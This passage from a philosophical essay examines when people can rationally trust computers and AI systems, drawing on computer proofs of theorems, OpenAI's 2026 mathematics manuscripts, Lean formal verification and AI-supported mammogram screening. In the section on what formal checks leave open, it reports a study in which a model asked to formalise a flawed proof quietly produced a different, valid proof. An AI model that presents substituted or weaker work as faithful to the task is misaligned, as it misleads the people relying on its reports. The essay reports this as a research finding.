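The entitlement is limited, since a belief with this default support can still be false if the speaker is mistaken or lying. The listener's entitlement is also not enough for knowledge. In one of Graham's examples, Sally knows that 65,537 is a prime number and tells Rick, who has no other grounds for believing it. Rick comes to know it too, but only because someone further back, in this case Sally, has adequate support for it. In 1993 Burge would have said that Rick's knowledge was a priori, meaning that it did not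 rest on the evidence of his senses, because Sally's did not and he needed only to understand her. Putting a computer in Sally's place gives the outline of a reply to Tymoczko, that a mathematician who reads the computer's result is no more relying on an experiment than Rick is.

Burge later abandoned part of this view. *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori* (Christensen and Kornblith, 1997) had objected that if Ben learns he only hallucinated Mary telling him about a stop sign, he is no longer justified in believing the sign is there, whereas a student who learns she hallucinated a diagram can still understand the proof it suggested. By 2011 Burge agreed, for a different reason, that what we learn from others always rests partly on perceiving their words. Tymoczko was therefore right that a belief taken from a computer depends on experience. But so does a belief in a theorem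 accepted on a colleague's word, so computers did not introduce this dependence into mathematics.

Burge kept the Acceptance Principle, which, unlike Foley's argument, doesn't need self-trust or similarity as a premise. If a being with alien senses and an alien history sent us messages we could understand, Burge's principle would give us a default right to believe them. Foley's argument would not do so until we had found the relevant similarities. Burge's argument could therefore cover AI systems that Foley's leaves out. However, step 3 of his argument is open to objection because a rational being can be badly informed. Fricker made the same point against the idea that all rational agents are reliable.

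### Whose message is it?

Few people would say that Appel and Haken's program was a rational being, but rational beings wrote it. They decided what "reducible" meant and made the program report it only under conditions they had specified. On this view the printout is more like a letter from them, and it is credible because they are. Burge's wording also allows another answer. Christensen and Kornblith quote him as defending reliance on "rational sources, or resources for reason", and memory is one of these resources. A computer that carries out a mathematician's instructions might be another, even if it has no reason of its own.

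Christensen and Kornblith use a clock in their argument that beliefs based on testimony depend on perception, and the example also helps with computer proofs. Ben can learn that it is three o'clock from Mary or from a clock. In both cases he perceives a representation whose meaning is conventional, without consciously inferring anything about the source's reliability. Yet a stopped clock is as easy to read as a working one. Its makers were rational and designed it to tell the time, but that doesn't help Ben unless the mechanism still works as they intended. Similarly, if the program's standing as a source derives from Appel and Haken, we can rely on it only as far as it did what they designed it to do, and Tymoczko worried about whether it did.

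The standing of a language model's output is harder to trace back to the model's makers. On 1 August 2026 the AI company OpenAI published ten mathematical results produced by one of its models. OpenAI explained in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its staff had helped to prepare the manuscripts and took responsibility for their correctness, while the model had generated the arguments. The staff therefore answer for these claims, much as a publisher might, but nobody had worked out the proofs before the model wrote them or specified the conditions under which it would call something proved. If step 2 applies to the arguments in these papers, the most obvious candidate for the rational source is the model.

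### Fluent and false

A much larger release tested the principle on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that the company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Before anyone found the errors, these papers presented their claims as true just as intelligibly as the rest.

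Burge allows for false beliefs with default support, so this doesn't refute him. The problem is with step 1. A person who can write thirty coherent pages about an obscure question in geometry has usually studied geometry for years, so the writing is evidence of knowledge. A language model's training makes it good at producing fluent text whether or not the mathematics is right, so its fluency is much weaker evidence. Someone could defend the principle by treating a model's authorship as a defeater, but then the principle would almost never give anyone a reason to believe a model.

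Some manuscripts were not even intelligible. The mathematician Melissa Lee wrote that a colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He presumably understood the claim but not the argument. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. His remark suggests that mathematicians don't trust human strangers much by default either, at least when the strangers claim to have solved a hard problem.

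### Checking every step

Mathematicians have a way to accept a proof without trusting whoever or whatever found it. They write it in a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs in a formal language. The one OpenAI used is called Lean. The procedure is roughly this:

1. Someone writes the theorem, and the definitions it depends on, in the formal language.
2. A person or an AI system writes a proof in the same language, using any method at all, including guesswork.
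3. The software translates the proof into a complete chain of elementary inferences.
4. A small program, called the kernel, checks every inference against fixed rules of logic and rejects the proof if a single one fails.
5. Readers confirm that the proof contains no "sorry", the keyword with which Lean users mark a step they have not proved, and no extra axioms. They can also run the check again on their own computers.

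If the kernel is sound and there are no such gaps or additions, even a dishonest or malfunctioning source cannot make it accept a false theorem. This is a third reason to accept a machine's result, besides similarity and track record. The reader need not know whether the model reasons as people do or how often it has been right before. She still has to trust the kernel, but it is short enough for experts to read, and they can test it against checkers written independently. Some of her confidence will come from the kernel's record on earlier proofs, but that is the record of one small program that many people use, and it supports every proof the kernel checks, however strange the source.

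Georges Gonthier, a computer scientist then at Microsoft Research, completed such a proof of the four colour theorem in 2005 with the proof assistant Coq. He worked from the newer proof with 633 arrangements and formalised the written argument as well as the computation. He also proved inside Coq that his test for reducibility was correct, so readers did not have to trust a special program for it. The proof is no easier to survey than before, and anyone who accepts it still depends on a physical machine, so Tymoczko's point about experience still holds. But Gonthier removed most of the reason to worry that Appel and Haken had made a mistake in their program.

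Outside mathematics, this method can answer only part of a question. The visitor's navigation program could supply a proof that its route is the shortest on its map, and a small checker could confirm the proof, but no proof could show that the map matches the streets.

### How mathematicians have treated the 2026 manuscripts

OpenAI's 722 manuscripts belong to 372 families of related results. Lean proofs exist for about 42 per cent of the main results, according to Infobae. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) counts 162 of the 722 manuscripts as checked in Lean, or 22 per cent. The two figures are compatible, since one family can contain several papers. OpenAI describes the collection as raw research data and acknowledges that some of the unformalised results could contain errors.

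Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof. Michael Douglas of Harvard said that the release began a new era, while the Association for Human Mathematics called it a display of power and asked mathematicians to stop collaborating with OpenAI.

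It is too early to judge the unformalised papers by the model's record. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a rate of 0.4 per cent, but that counts only the errors found within a day. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and Sutherland has asked the company to also publish the ones the model failed to solve. That would show how often the model produces something OpenAI thinks worth releasing. To learn how often the released papers are correct, experts would have to check a representative sample in full.

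An announcement carries little weight without a proof that others can check. On 26 October OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework in physics, which is part of another famous open problem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that the company has not released the 1,147-page proof because a committee of five physicists is holding it back until they are convinced that it is correct, despite the company's word and the model's earlier successes.

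### What the check leaves open

A kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it cannot check that the statement is the one people had in mind. If someone formalises the four colour theorem but accidentally defines a map as having at most four countries, the theorem becomes trivial and the kernel will accept a proof of it. A person has to read the definitions to catch this, which is much less work than reading the proof. Readers can also misunderstand what a correct statement covers. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations for the flow of fluids always have well-behaved solutions. When the company published the proof and its Lean version, The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* found that their claim was narrower than the one in the announcement.

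A Lean proof also does not show that the written proof beside it is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a bad proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the expression equals 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model returned a valid proof that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). In such a task the model can keep revising until the kernel accepts a proof, and the kernel does not check whether that proof follows the original argument.

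Bastounis and his co-authors found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma in the paper gives a bound that uses four extra derivatives of a function, but the corresponding Lean theorem needs five, so it proves something weaker. Elsewhere the paper and the Lean code reach different bounds by different arguments. Bastounis and his co-authors do not claim the paper is wrong. According to the Hindustan Times, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

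These findings give little reason to doubt the theorem, provided that its formal statement is right. But they matter to a mathematician who wants to use the paper's stronger lemma, because she cannot cite the Lean check as support for it. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result concerns a method that would work for every text, and it doesn't prevent an expert from comparing one theorem with its formal version.

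Someone has to check that the formal statement in Lean expresses the theorem. Most people cannot read Lean, so they have to take the word of a mathematician who has read the statement. So even with a formally checked proof, they need some reason to trust another person.

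## Mammogram readers: trust that rests on a record of results

A small program can check whether a step in a proof follows, but nothing comparable can check whether a shadow on an X-ray is a tumour. Hospitals nevertheless use software to help read mammograms, X-ray images in which doctors look for early breast cancer. The software is opaque, and we have no particular reason to think it examines an image the way a radiologist does, so the similarity argument gives no reason to trust it. A radiologist who trusts it would most naturally cite its results as the reason. If the record-only view is right about any machine, it should be right about this one.

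### The Swedish trial

The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial in Sweden, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI. Swedish radiologists normally work by double reading, in which two of them read every examination. Between April 2021 and December 2022 the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites either to double reading or to reading with AI support. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe the AI-supported procedure:

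1. A program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read the examination if the score was below 10, and two read it if the score was 10.
3. The radiologist could see the score from the start. The program also marked suspicious spots on the image, but she had instructions to switch these marks on only at the end of her own reading.
4. If the score was in roughly the top 1 per cent, she had instructions to recall the woman for further tests, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.
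5. Radiologists made every final decision, and could refer a difficult case to a meeting of two colleagues.

The trial's main outcome, interval cancer, took longer to measure. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, either before the next round or within two years of a woman's last screening. Once the follow-up was complete, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported these cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The table combines both sets of results.

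| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| False positives (recalled, but no cancer) | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 per 1,000 | 1.76 per 1,000 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers caught at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
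| Specificity (share of healthy women not recalled) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI support, radiologists found 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The rate of interval cancers was 0.88 times the rate in the other group (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to call AI support no worse if it raised this rate by less than 20 per cent, and it met that standard. AI support may also have lowered the rate, but the trial cannot show that it did, because the confidence interval includes 1.

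The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without it, a difference of 11, although radiologists using the program had found 76 more cancers at screening. Presumably many of the extra cancers would otherwise have been found at the next round. Some might never have harmed the women who had them, a known problem with screening. Hernström and colleagues report somewhat reassuring results on this point. AI support did not increase the number of low-grade in situ cancers, which are among the least dangerous, and most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

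To establish a track record, someone has to find out which answers were right, and here that took a lot of work. Pathologists examined tissue from the women who were recalled, and the researchers used a regional cancer registry to find cancers in the others. A missed tumour doesn't appear in the record until somebody diagnoses it. So trusting the machine's record requires trusting the people who compiled it.

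### A record of people and software together

MASAI did not test the program working alone. The program put 655 examinations in its highest-risk group, and radiologists recalled only 38.9 per cent of those women, dismissing about 400 of its most serious warnings. They were right to dismiss many of these. Screening or follow-up found cancer in only about 420 women in the whole AI-supported group, so even if all of them had been among the 655, at least 235 of the warnings would have been false alarms.

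The results also changed during the trial, although it used a single version of the program. In the first 80,033 women, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. By the end, the figures were 6.4 and 5.0. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were learning to read with the program, and perhaps trusted it more as they found out which of the women they had recalled had cancer. If so, they were building their own small record of the program's results.

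Other programmes have reported gains. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens and false positives fell from 2.39 to 1.63 per cent. In a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it. Neither study was randomised, so differences between the groups of women or radiologists could account for part of the gain.

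A good result for one way of using AI in mammography is some evidence about the others, but it is not part of their track record. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, pooled MASAI with two other prospective trials and got a detection rate 1.13 times that of standard reading, with a confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.55. The reviewers advised against using this figure because the trials addressed different questions. ScreenTrustCAD, in Sweden, replaced one of two radiologists with AI. It also tested AI alone, which found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists did. In the third trial, in Korea, radiologists each read alone with AI support.

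### Computational reliabilism

Computational reliabilism is the philosophical theory that best fits this practice. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, developed it for computer simulations, which involve too many steps for a person to check. They concluded that a person is justified in believing a simulation's result, even without checking each step, if the simulation is a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They adapted the idea from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who compared a reliable process to a good espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good, whereas a good cup from a bad machine is just luck.

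What shows that a process is reliable? Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence:

1. Verification and validation. Programmers check that the software correctly solves the equations it is supposed to solve, and compare its output with measurements of the real world.
2. Robustness analysis. Researchers build several different models and look for results that all of them share, since these are less likely to come from a quirk of one model.
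3. A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations. Methods that work tend to survive, and programmers learn to avoid the ones that failed.
4. Expert knowledge. Specialists judge whether the model makes sense, though Durán and Formanek consider this rather weak evidence on its own.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extended the theory to machine learning and sorted the evidence into three types. These concern how well the program performs technically, such as its error rates and results on unfamiliar data, whether it fits established scientific knowledge, and whether scientists and others have debated it, tested it and repeated its results. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) adds another indicator, complementarity, which usually means that people and AI do better together than either does alone. MASAI cannot establish complementarity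 in that sense, because no group of women had their mammograms read by the program alone.

Computational reliabilism is often close to the record-only view, but Durán says that reliability is "not merely a matter of track record", because a program is reliable if it would usually be right over a suitable range of cases, even if no one has tried it on them. Knowledge of how a machine works can therefore count as evidence alongside its record, as with the new pocket calculator.

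Durán uses a study by the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang to argue that a good score is not enough. Wu and Zhang trained a program to sort photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals, and it scored 0.954 on a standard measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which suggests that its original score reflected some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán denies that this justifies believing that a given person is a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and the program has no connection with anything we know about them.

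A defender of the record-only view can accept Durán's verdict and still explain it by pointing to problems with the record. Wu and Zhang scored the program on whether a photograph came from the set of convicted or wanted people, not on whether the person in it was a criminal. The program might have succeeded because the two sets were collected differently. This reply seems only partly right to me, because we need to know something about crime to see that the score measures the wrong thing, and no list of correct classifications supplies that knowledge.

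Evidence of reliability must itself be reliable. Durán and Formanek accept this and admit they cannot say where the chain of support ends. Foley's account suggests that it ends with people using faculties they trust without proof. In MASAI, the chain leads back to pathologists looking at tissue. Most people can examine very little of the chain themselves. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, which starts from computational reliabilism, argues that it is irresponsible for users and the public to simply assume that a system's results are correct. But a woman who receives a letter about her mammogram can do little more than ask whether competent people have tested the system.

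### How a record replaces similarity

An example with invented numbers shows how trust from similarity and trust from a record can combine. Suppose a radiologist wants to estimate how often a new colleague and an unfamiliar program are right about difficult images. For each, she uses a count of right answers and a count of wrong answers, and her estimate is the right answers divided by the total. The two counts define what statisticians call a Beta distribution, written Beta(16, 4) for sixteen right and four wrong.

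She has never seen the colleague work, but she knows roughly how often she is right and that the colleague has similar eyesight and training. She therefore starts as if she had already seen the colleague get 16 answers right out of 20. She knows nothing about the program, so she starts it at Beta(1, 1), an estimate of one half, which expresses ignorance rather than distrust. She then sees the colleague and the program each get 18 out of 20 right. Later both face a new kind of case, and she decides that each old result should count for only a tenth as much.

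| | Colleague | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Before any results | 16/20 = 0.80 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| After 18 right out of 20 | 34/40 = 0.85 | 19/22 = 0.86 |
| On a new kind of case | 17.8/22 = 0.81 | 2.8/4 = 0.70 |

After twenty results, similarity no longer gives the radiologist a reason to prefer the colleague on familiar cases. On the new kind of case, the colleague regains the advantage, because their shared eyesight and training still apply while most of the program's record does not. The estimate of the program's accuracy is also far less certain, since it now rests on the equivalent of four answers.

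A longer record would help the program. If it had got 180 out of 200 right, a tenth of that record would count as 18 out of 20, and its estimate for the new cases would again be 0.86. But if the old results give her no information about the new cases, its estimate stays at 0.50 however long the record is. Choosing the fraction is the hard part, because the old results are compatible with any fraction. A record supports new judgments only if the new cases resemble the old ones in the ways that matter to the person or program judging them.

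For people, shared faculties help support that assumption. The radiologist knows from her own work that poor positioning makes an image hard to read and that the manufacturer's logo in the corner makes no difference, and she can expect the same to be true for her colleague. She has no such knowledge of the program, whose readings might depend heavily on the logo. Similarity to oneself is therefore useful even when there is a record of results, because it helps show how far that record can be generalized.

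Fricker could object that this attributes to shared faculties what is due to training. Most of the 16 right answers in the example reflect medical education, and if the colleague's training had not covered the new kind of case, her head start ought to shrink too. This is a fair objection to the number, but we still know something from ordinary eyesight about which changes in an image a human reader can ignore.

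### When the hospital changes

A hospital might send its most worrying patients to one X-ray machine that leaves a faint mark on every image. A program trained there could learn to treat the mark as a sign of cancer. Its record at that hospital would be excellent, but it would be nearly useless elsewhere. A radiologist who moved from that hospital to another would probably never notice the mark.

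Durán's example of a system that did worse abroad is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer diagnoses and treatments. He describes it as a success in the United States, while noting reports that IBM had exaggerated many of its claims. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the judgment of local doctors. Durán concludes that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. But this comparison measures agreement, not accuracy. Doctors in different countries may reasonably recommend different treatments, so some of the mismatches may not have been errors.

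Breast screening provides a milder example. The program Mirai estimates a woman's future risk of breast cancer from her mammogram, and its developers trained it on images from Hologic machines. *DL risk scores flag interval cancers in breast screening* reports that Mirai predicted interval cancers in the second and third years better from GE HealthCare images than from Philips images. This may be because the GE images are more like its training images. Mirai's overall performance was still comparable to earlier results.

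Performance does not always fall. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* simulated the use of AI as one of two readers on 275,900 past cases from seven screening sites in two countries, with mammography machines from four makers. The results were no worse than those of two human readers at every site and for every make. The simulation also sent 12.3 per cent of cases to a further reader to settle disagreements, instead of 3.3 per cent, and that human check may have hidden some of the program's mistakes. Still, this is the right kind of evidence for claiming that a record will transfer, because it covers varied conditions and examines each separately.

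MASAI varied much less. All the images came from one make of machine, and the researchers used one version of one program. Sweden also recalls fewer women than many countries do. Hernström and colleagues acknowledge these limits and add that they had no data on race or ethnicity. The program's makers had set its scores so that about a tenth of examinations would get each score, but only 7.2 per cent of the Swedish women scored 10. This did no obvious harm, but it shows that settings chosen on one set of images may not fit another exactly.

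Two copies of the same version of the software give the same score to the same image, so a hospital can rely on the record from another hospital. We can infer much less about one radiologist from her colleague's results. The software's advantage lasts only until the next update, when someone has to check whether the new version resembles its predecessor in the respects that made the old one reliable.

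### Must a doctor defer to a better record?

If a program has a better record than a doctor on cases just like the one in front of her, how much should its answer count against her own view? In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) considers two answers: preemption, in which the program's answer replaces her own reasons, and the total-evidence view, in which she weighs its answer together with them. Lange calls a system that is in a much better position than its user an artificial epistemic authority. He does not require it to have beliefs or to resemble the user in any way, but whether people should treat such a system like a human expert is a separate question.

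The case for preemption is the track-record argument, which Lange traces to Zagzebski and the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose the program is right in 90 cases out of 100, the doctor is right in 70, and their mistakes are unrelated, though real readers' mistakes may be related. On yes-or-no questions, they will both be right in 63 cases and disagree in 34, and the program will be right in 27 of those 34. The doctor will be right in 90 cases if she always defers, but in only 80 if she follows her own view in a randomly chosen half of the disagreements. The argument depends only on reliability, so it applies to machines as well as to people.

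But it assumes that the doctor cannot tell which disagreements she is likely to win. Suppose that in four of them she has an older image that the program never received, and that she is right in three of those four. If she overrules the program only in those four cases, she is right in 92 cases instead of 90. This is Lange's first objection to preemption, that authorities do not know everything, and he thinks it is more serious for AI. When an opaque system has an impressive record, people can easily assume that it has already taken everything into account.

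His second objection is that people can become trapped in a community that trusts a bad authority. Lange argues that AI systems show fewer of the inconsistencies and visible biases that often expose a bad human authority, and that they may also shape what their users see. This danger seems greater for systems that select news than for a program that scores X-rays, because the program's mistakes eventually appear in a cancer registry. The third objection is that a doctor who replaces her own reasons with an unexplained output is left with none. A defender of preemption can reply that she still has one very good reason, the program's record. But she loses an understanding of the diagnosis, which matters if she has to explain it to a patient or notice when it is wrong.

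Lange therefore prefers the total-evidence view. He says that a user should defer by default to a system with a well-established advantage, but should withhold or reconsider deference under any of four conditions. Breast screening provides an example of each:

1. The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system. A hospital with a different make of X-ray machine from MASAI's would have to consider this.
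2. There is evidence of bias or recurring errors. Radiologists with AI support found 31 invasive lobular cancers, a type that can be hard to see, while those without it found 40. The difference may be chance, but a programme would want to watch it.
3. A comparably reliable person or system disagrees. A second radiologist may read the image differently.
4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. In the AI-supported group, radiologists recalled 169 women because of symptoms the women had reported, which do not appear in an image.

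It is less clear that this is an alternative to preemption. When none of the four conditions holds, the user defers under Lange's rule. A doctor who disagrees with the program for reasons it has probably taken into account would then set those reasons aside, as a preemptionist would advise. Preemptionists also already accept that evidence against an authority can cancel its standing. The main remaining difference is that Lange wants the doctor to keep making her own reading even while she defers.

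The answer also depends on who is deferring. MASAI's radiologists could read the images themselves, which let them dismiss about 400 of the program's warnings. The women they screened mostly had no opinion about their images to weigh against the result, so under both views they should have accepted it unless they had noticed something like a lump.

Lange thinks that few current AI systems meet the standard for deference, but that narrow medical imaging programs come close when they have been through rigorous clinical tests and doctors can question their results. He also expects his view to protect doctors' skills, because they have to stay alert for the four conditions. MASAI's instruction to read each image before switching on the marks is a practical way to do this. But the program also gives radiologists fewer images to read. With the trial's 44 per cent reduction, a radiologist who read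 5,000 examinations a year would read about 2,800, and would have that much less practice at noticing when the program is wrong.

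## The proposal to treat an opaque AI system like a human expert

A woman who has a mammogram can't check the radiologist's judgment any more than she could check a program's, but people still consider it reasonable for her to believe the radiologist. Some philosophers use this comparison to decide when people should trust opaque AI systems. They argue that a system might deserve the trust we give experts if it has the same role in relation to us, whatever goes on inside it. The argument from similarity would then still work for AI systems, because a program can do a radiologist's job without seeing the way a radiologist does.

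### Why laypeople defer to experts

The philosopher John Hardwig described the relation in his 1985 article "Epistemic Dependence". Suppose a patient believes that she has an ulcer because her doctor believes it. She is not competent to do the tests herself or to assess the doctor's evidence, and may not even understand how it supports the diagnosis. Hardwig thinks her belief can still be rational, because she can have good reasons to believe that the doctor has good reasons. *AI and the expert* (Ross 2022) explains that, on Hardwig's view, she has more reason to accept the doctor's judgment than her own, even when the two conflict.

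Foley asks what other people have in common with me. Hardwig's argument does not start from trust in oneself, because I go to an expert for something I lack.

The patient's ignorance explains only why she needs help, since she would be just as ignorant if she had consulted a quack. Hardwig assumes that the expert is genuine, so much of the justification has to come from the patient's grounds for thinking so, such as the doctor's licence. Ross says that trust in experts rests on the nature of expertise and on institutions that verify it, not on faith in the expert's moral goodness. She argues that neither the expertise nor the institutions have to be human, so an AI system could in principle earn the same trust.

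### Ross's three conditions

Ross combines Hardwig's last two points and adapts the resulting three conditions to opaque AI. In her version, a transparent model is roughly one whose workings people can follow.

| Hardwig: deferring to an expert | Ross: deferring to an opaque AI system | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| The layperson has not done the reasoning herself. | Neither humans nor transparent models have done the task on the scale on which the system will do it. | One person's inexperience becomes a gap in what anyone has done, and scale now matters. |
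| She is not capable of doing it. | Transparent models are not practically capable of the task. | The alternative to deferring is a machine we understand better, so the answer can change as technology improves. |
| She cannot assess the evidence or see how it supports the conclusion. | We cannot satisfactorily explain the system in a reasonable time, given the urgency of the task. | The ignorance is everyone's, and there is a time limit. |

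Some of these changes arise because Hardwig asks when a belief is rational, while Ross asks when it is ethical to accept a decision that nobody can explain. If a transparent system would do equally well, choosing the opaque one gives up an explanation for no benefit.

The requirement about scale is the hardest to defend. Ross observes that it would rule out many current uses of opaque AI. It also seems to rule out the program in the Swedish mammography trial, because radiologists there already read every examination twice. Yet radiologists who used the program found more cancers than those who relied on double reading. Later in the article, Ross instead asks whether a transparent process, human or artificial, could do the task equally well. That is a better test, because people may have long done a task on a large scale but less well than an opaque system.

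Whether transparent models can perform as well as opaque ones is disputed. Ross quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who wrote in 2019 that if a pattern is important enough for an opaque model to use, a transparent model might find it too. Rudin had not yet found a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box. Ross replies that equal performance is not guaranteed, partly because researchers learn to build opaque models rather than transparent ones.

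The condition about explanation makes the largest difference. A doctor's reasoning is opaque to her patient but usually not to another doctor, who can question her and catch a mistake. The patient benefits from this even without asking for a second opinion. With an opaque AI system, the makers may be no better able than the patient to explain why it gave a particular answer. Hardwig's layperson depends on people who understand the reasoning, whereas Ross's conditions can be met even if nobody does.

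A system could meet all three conditions without being any good. A program that guesses at random when earthquakes will strike could do so, because people and transparent models cannot predict earthquakes either and the program might be impossible to explain. Ross therefore also requires reliability, and asks whether the benefits of success outweigh both the harm from failure and the harm from leaving the task undone.

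### Bell's model of the machine as a testifier

Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a master's thesis at Virginia Tech, offers a general justification for carrying conditions over from people to machines, as Ross does. Philosophers usually hold that testimony requires an intention to communicate, which is a mental state, and Bell presumes that present AI systems have no mental states. He proposes that we reason about them as if they were human testifiers, just as chemists use ball-and-stick models to reason about molecules.

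He takes his test for a good model from the philosopher Mary Hesse, who set out an account of analogy in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966). An engineer who puts a small copy of an aeroplane wing in a wind tunnel can illustrate her three conditions:

1. The model has observable properties that resemble those of the target. The copy has the shape of the real wing.
2. These properties are causally related, in the model, to the property of interest. The copy's shape helps to produce its lift.
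3. The essential properties and causal relations of the model are not known to differ from those of the target. The engineer knows of nothing about the real wing, such as a coating of ice, that would alter its lift.

Bell widens the causal condition to include cases where something has one property in virtue of having another. An expert deserves deference in virtue of being competent, but competence doesn't cause this in the way that shape causes lift. Bell also narrows the condition about differences, so that a difference counts against the analogy only if it would break the connection between the shared properties and the property of interest. For example, experts can feel hurt when we doubt them and AI systems presumably cannot, but this difference doesn't affect whether their answers are right.

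Bell lists seventeen pairs of similar properties of human experts and opaque AI systems. An expert's competence in a field corresponds to the reliability of a system's outputs in that field, her biases to inappropriate gaps in its training data, and her evidence to the information its algorithm can reach. An expert's tailoring of advice to an audience corresponds to a system's sensitivity to the user's input. Both have a track record. Bell's separate list of differences includes people's beliefs, sincerity and personal stake in being right, and the machines' training data, further training by developers, and possible hacking.

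Bell applies the method to choosing between two AI systems that disagree. The philosopher Alvin Goldman discussed the same problem for human experts. A layperson can consider what other experts think, each expert's past record, and any sign of interests or bias. Bell thinks these considerations carry over to machines, because they matter only as evidence of who is likely to be right.

The comparison with human experts also helps to correct bad translations of the conditions for trusting them. If we adapted Hardwig's first condition literally, people could defer to an AI only if no person or transparent system had already done the task. Bell points out that this would let people defer to a machine on something they could easily work out for themselves. The remedy is to identify what else makes deference to human experts reasonable and add it.

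Bell concedes that his method is probably wrong for questions that depend on a system's internal makeup. It suits what he calls "easy" questions, which are about the roles that people and machines play. His example of a "hard" question is what characteristics a language model must have for its outputs to justify a belief. He suggests that the method can still help indirectly with hard questions by clarifying what role the system has to fill.

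### Two readers with the same record

People often want to know whether a source that has been right so far will be right about a new kind of case. Whether this question is easy in Bell's sense depends on whether the source's internal make-up affects the answer.

Consider again a program that has learned to treat a hospital's mark on an image as a sign of cancer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test at this hospital uses 1,000 images, half of them showing cancer. The mark is on 450 of the 500 images with cancer and 50 of the 500 without it, so a program that reports cancer whenever it detects the mark is right 900 times. A radiologist who looks at the tissue is also right 900 times. Both then take a similar test at a hospital that does not mark its images. The program calls every image healthy, so it is right only 500 times and misses every cancer. The radiologist may do a little worse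 on an unfamiliar machine, but we have no reason to expect so large a drop.

Before the move, a patient could see no difference between the radiologist's role and the program's. They had the same record in the same job, and she could not follow the reasoning of either. The important difference was in how they worked. The radiologist's good record at one hospital and reliability at the next both come from an ability to recognise tumours, but nothing connects the program's record at one hospital to its reliability at the next.

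Once somebody discovers what the program is doing, Bell's version of Hesse's third condition gives the right answer, because this difference breaks the connection. But the condition covers only known differences. The less people know about how a system works, the fewer differences they can point to and the more easily the analogy passes, which is awkward for a test meant for opaque systems. Bell could reply that we already know one relevant difference: such systems learn from a training set that may not resemble the cases they will be used on. But if that is enough to block the analogy, it will block it for most new kinds of case.

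He has another reply, since he allows the modeller to adjust the human model. He suggests imagining an AI system that talks to patients without emotion as a nurse who lacks normal emotional responses. We could likewise imagine the mammogram program as a doctor who learned from one hospital's images and was never told what a tumour is. Few people would want her to read images elsewhere, so this model would rightly discourage us from using the program elsewhere. But we can't know that this is the right doctor to imagine unless we already know something about how the program learned.

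This does not mean that a reliable machine has to work as people do. Testing the program on images from many hospitals would have exposed its mistake without anyone looking inside it. A record of performance on varied cases can therefore make up for not knowing how a system works. When new cases closely resemble the old ones, comparing the program with an expert leads to a sensible conclusion, but the program's record alone would have supported the same one.

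### Is there a double standard?

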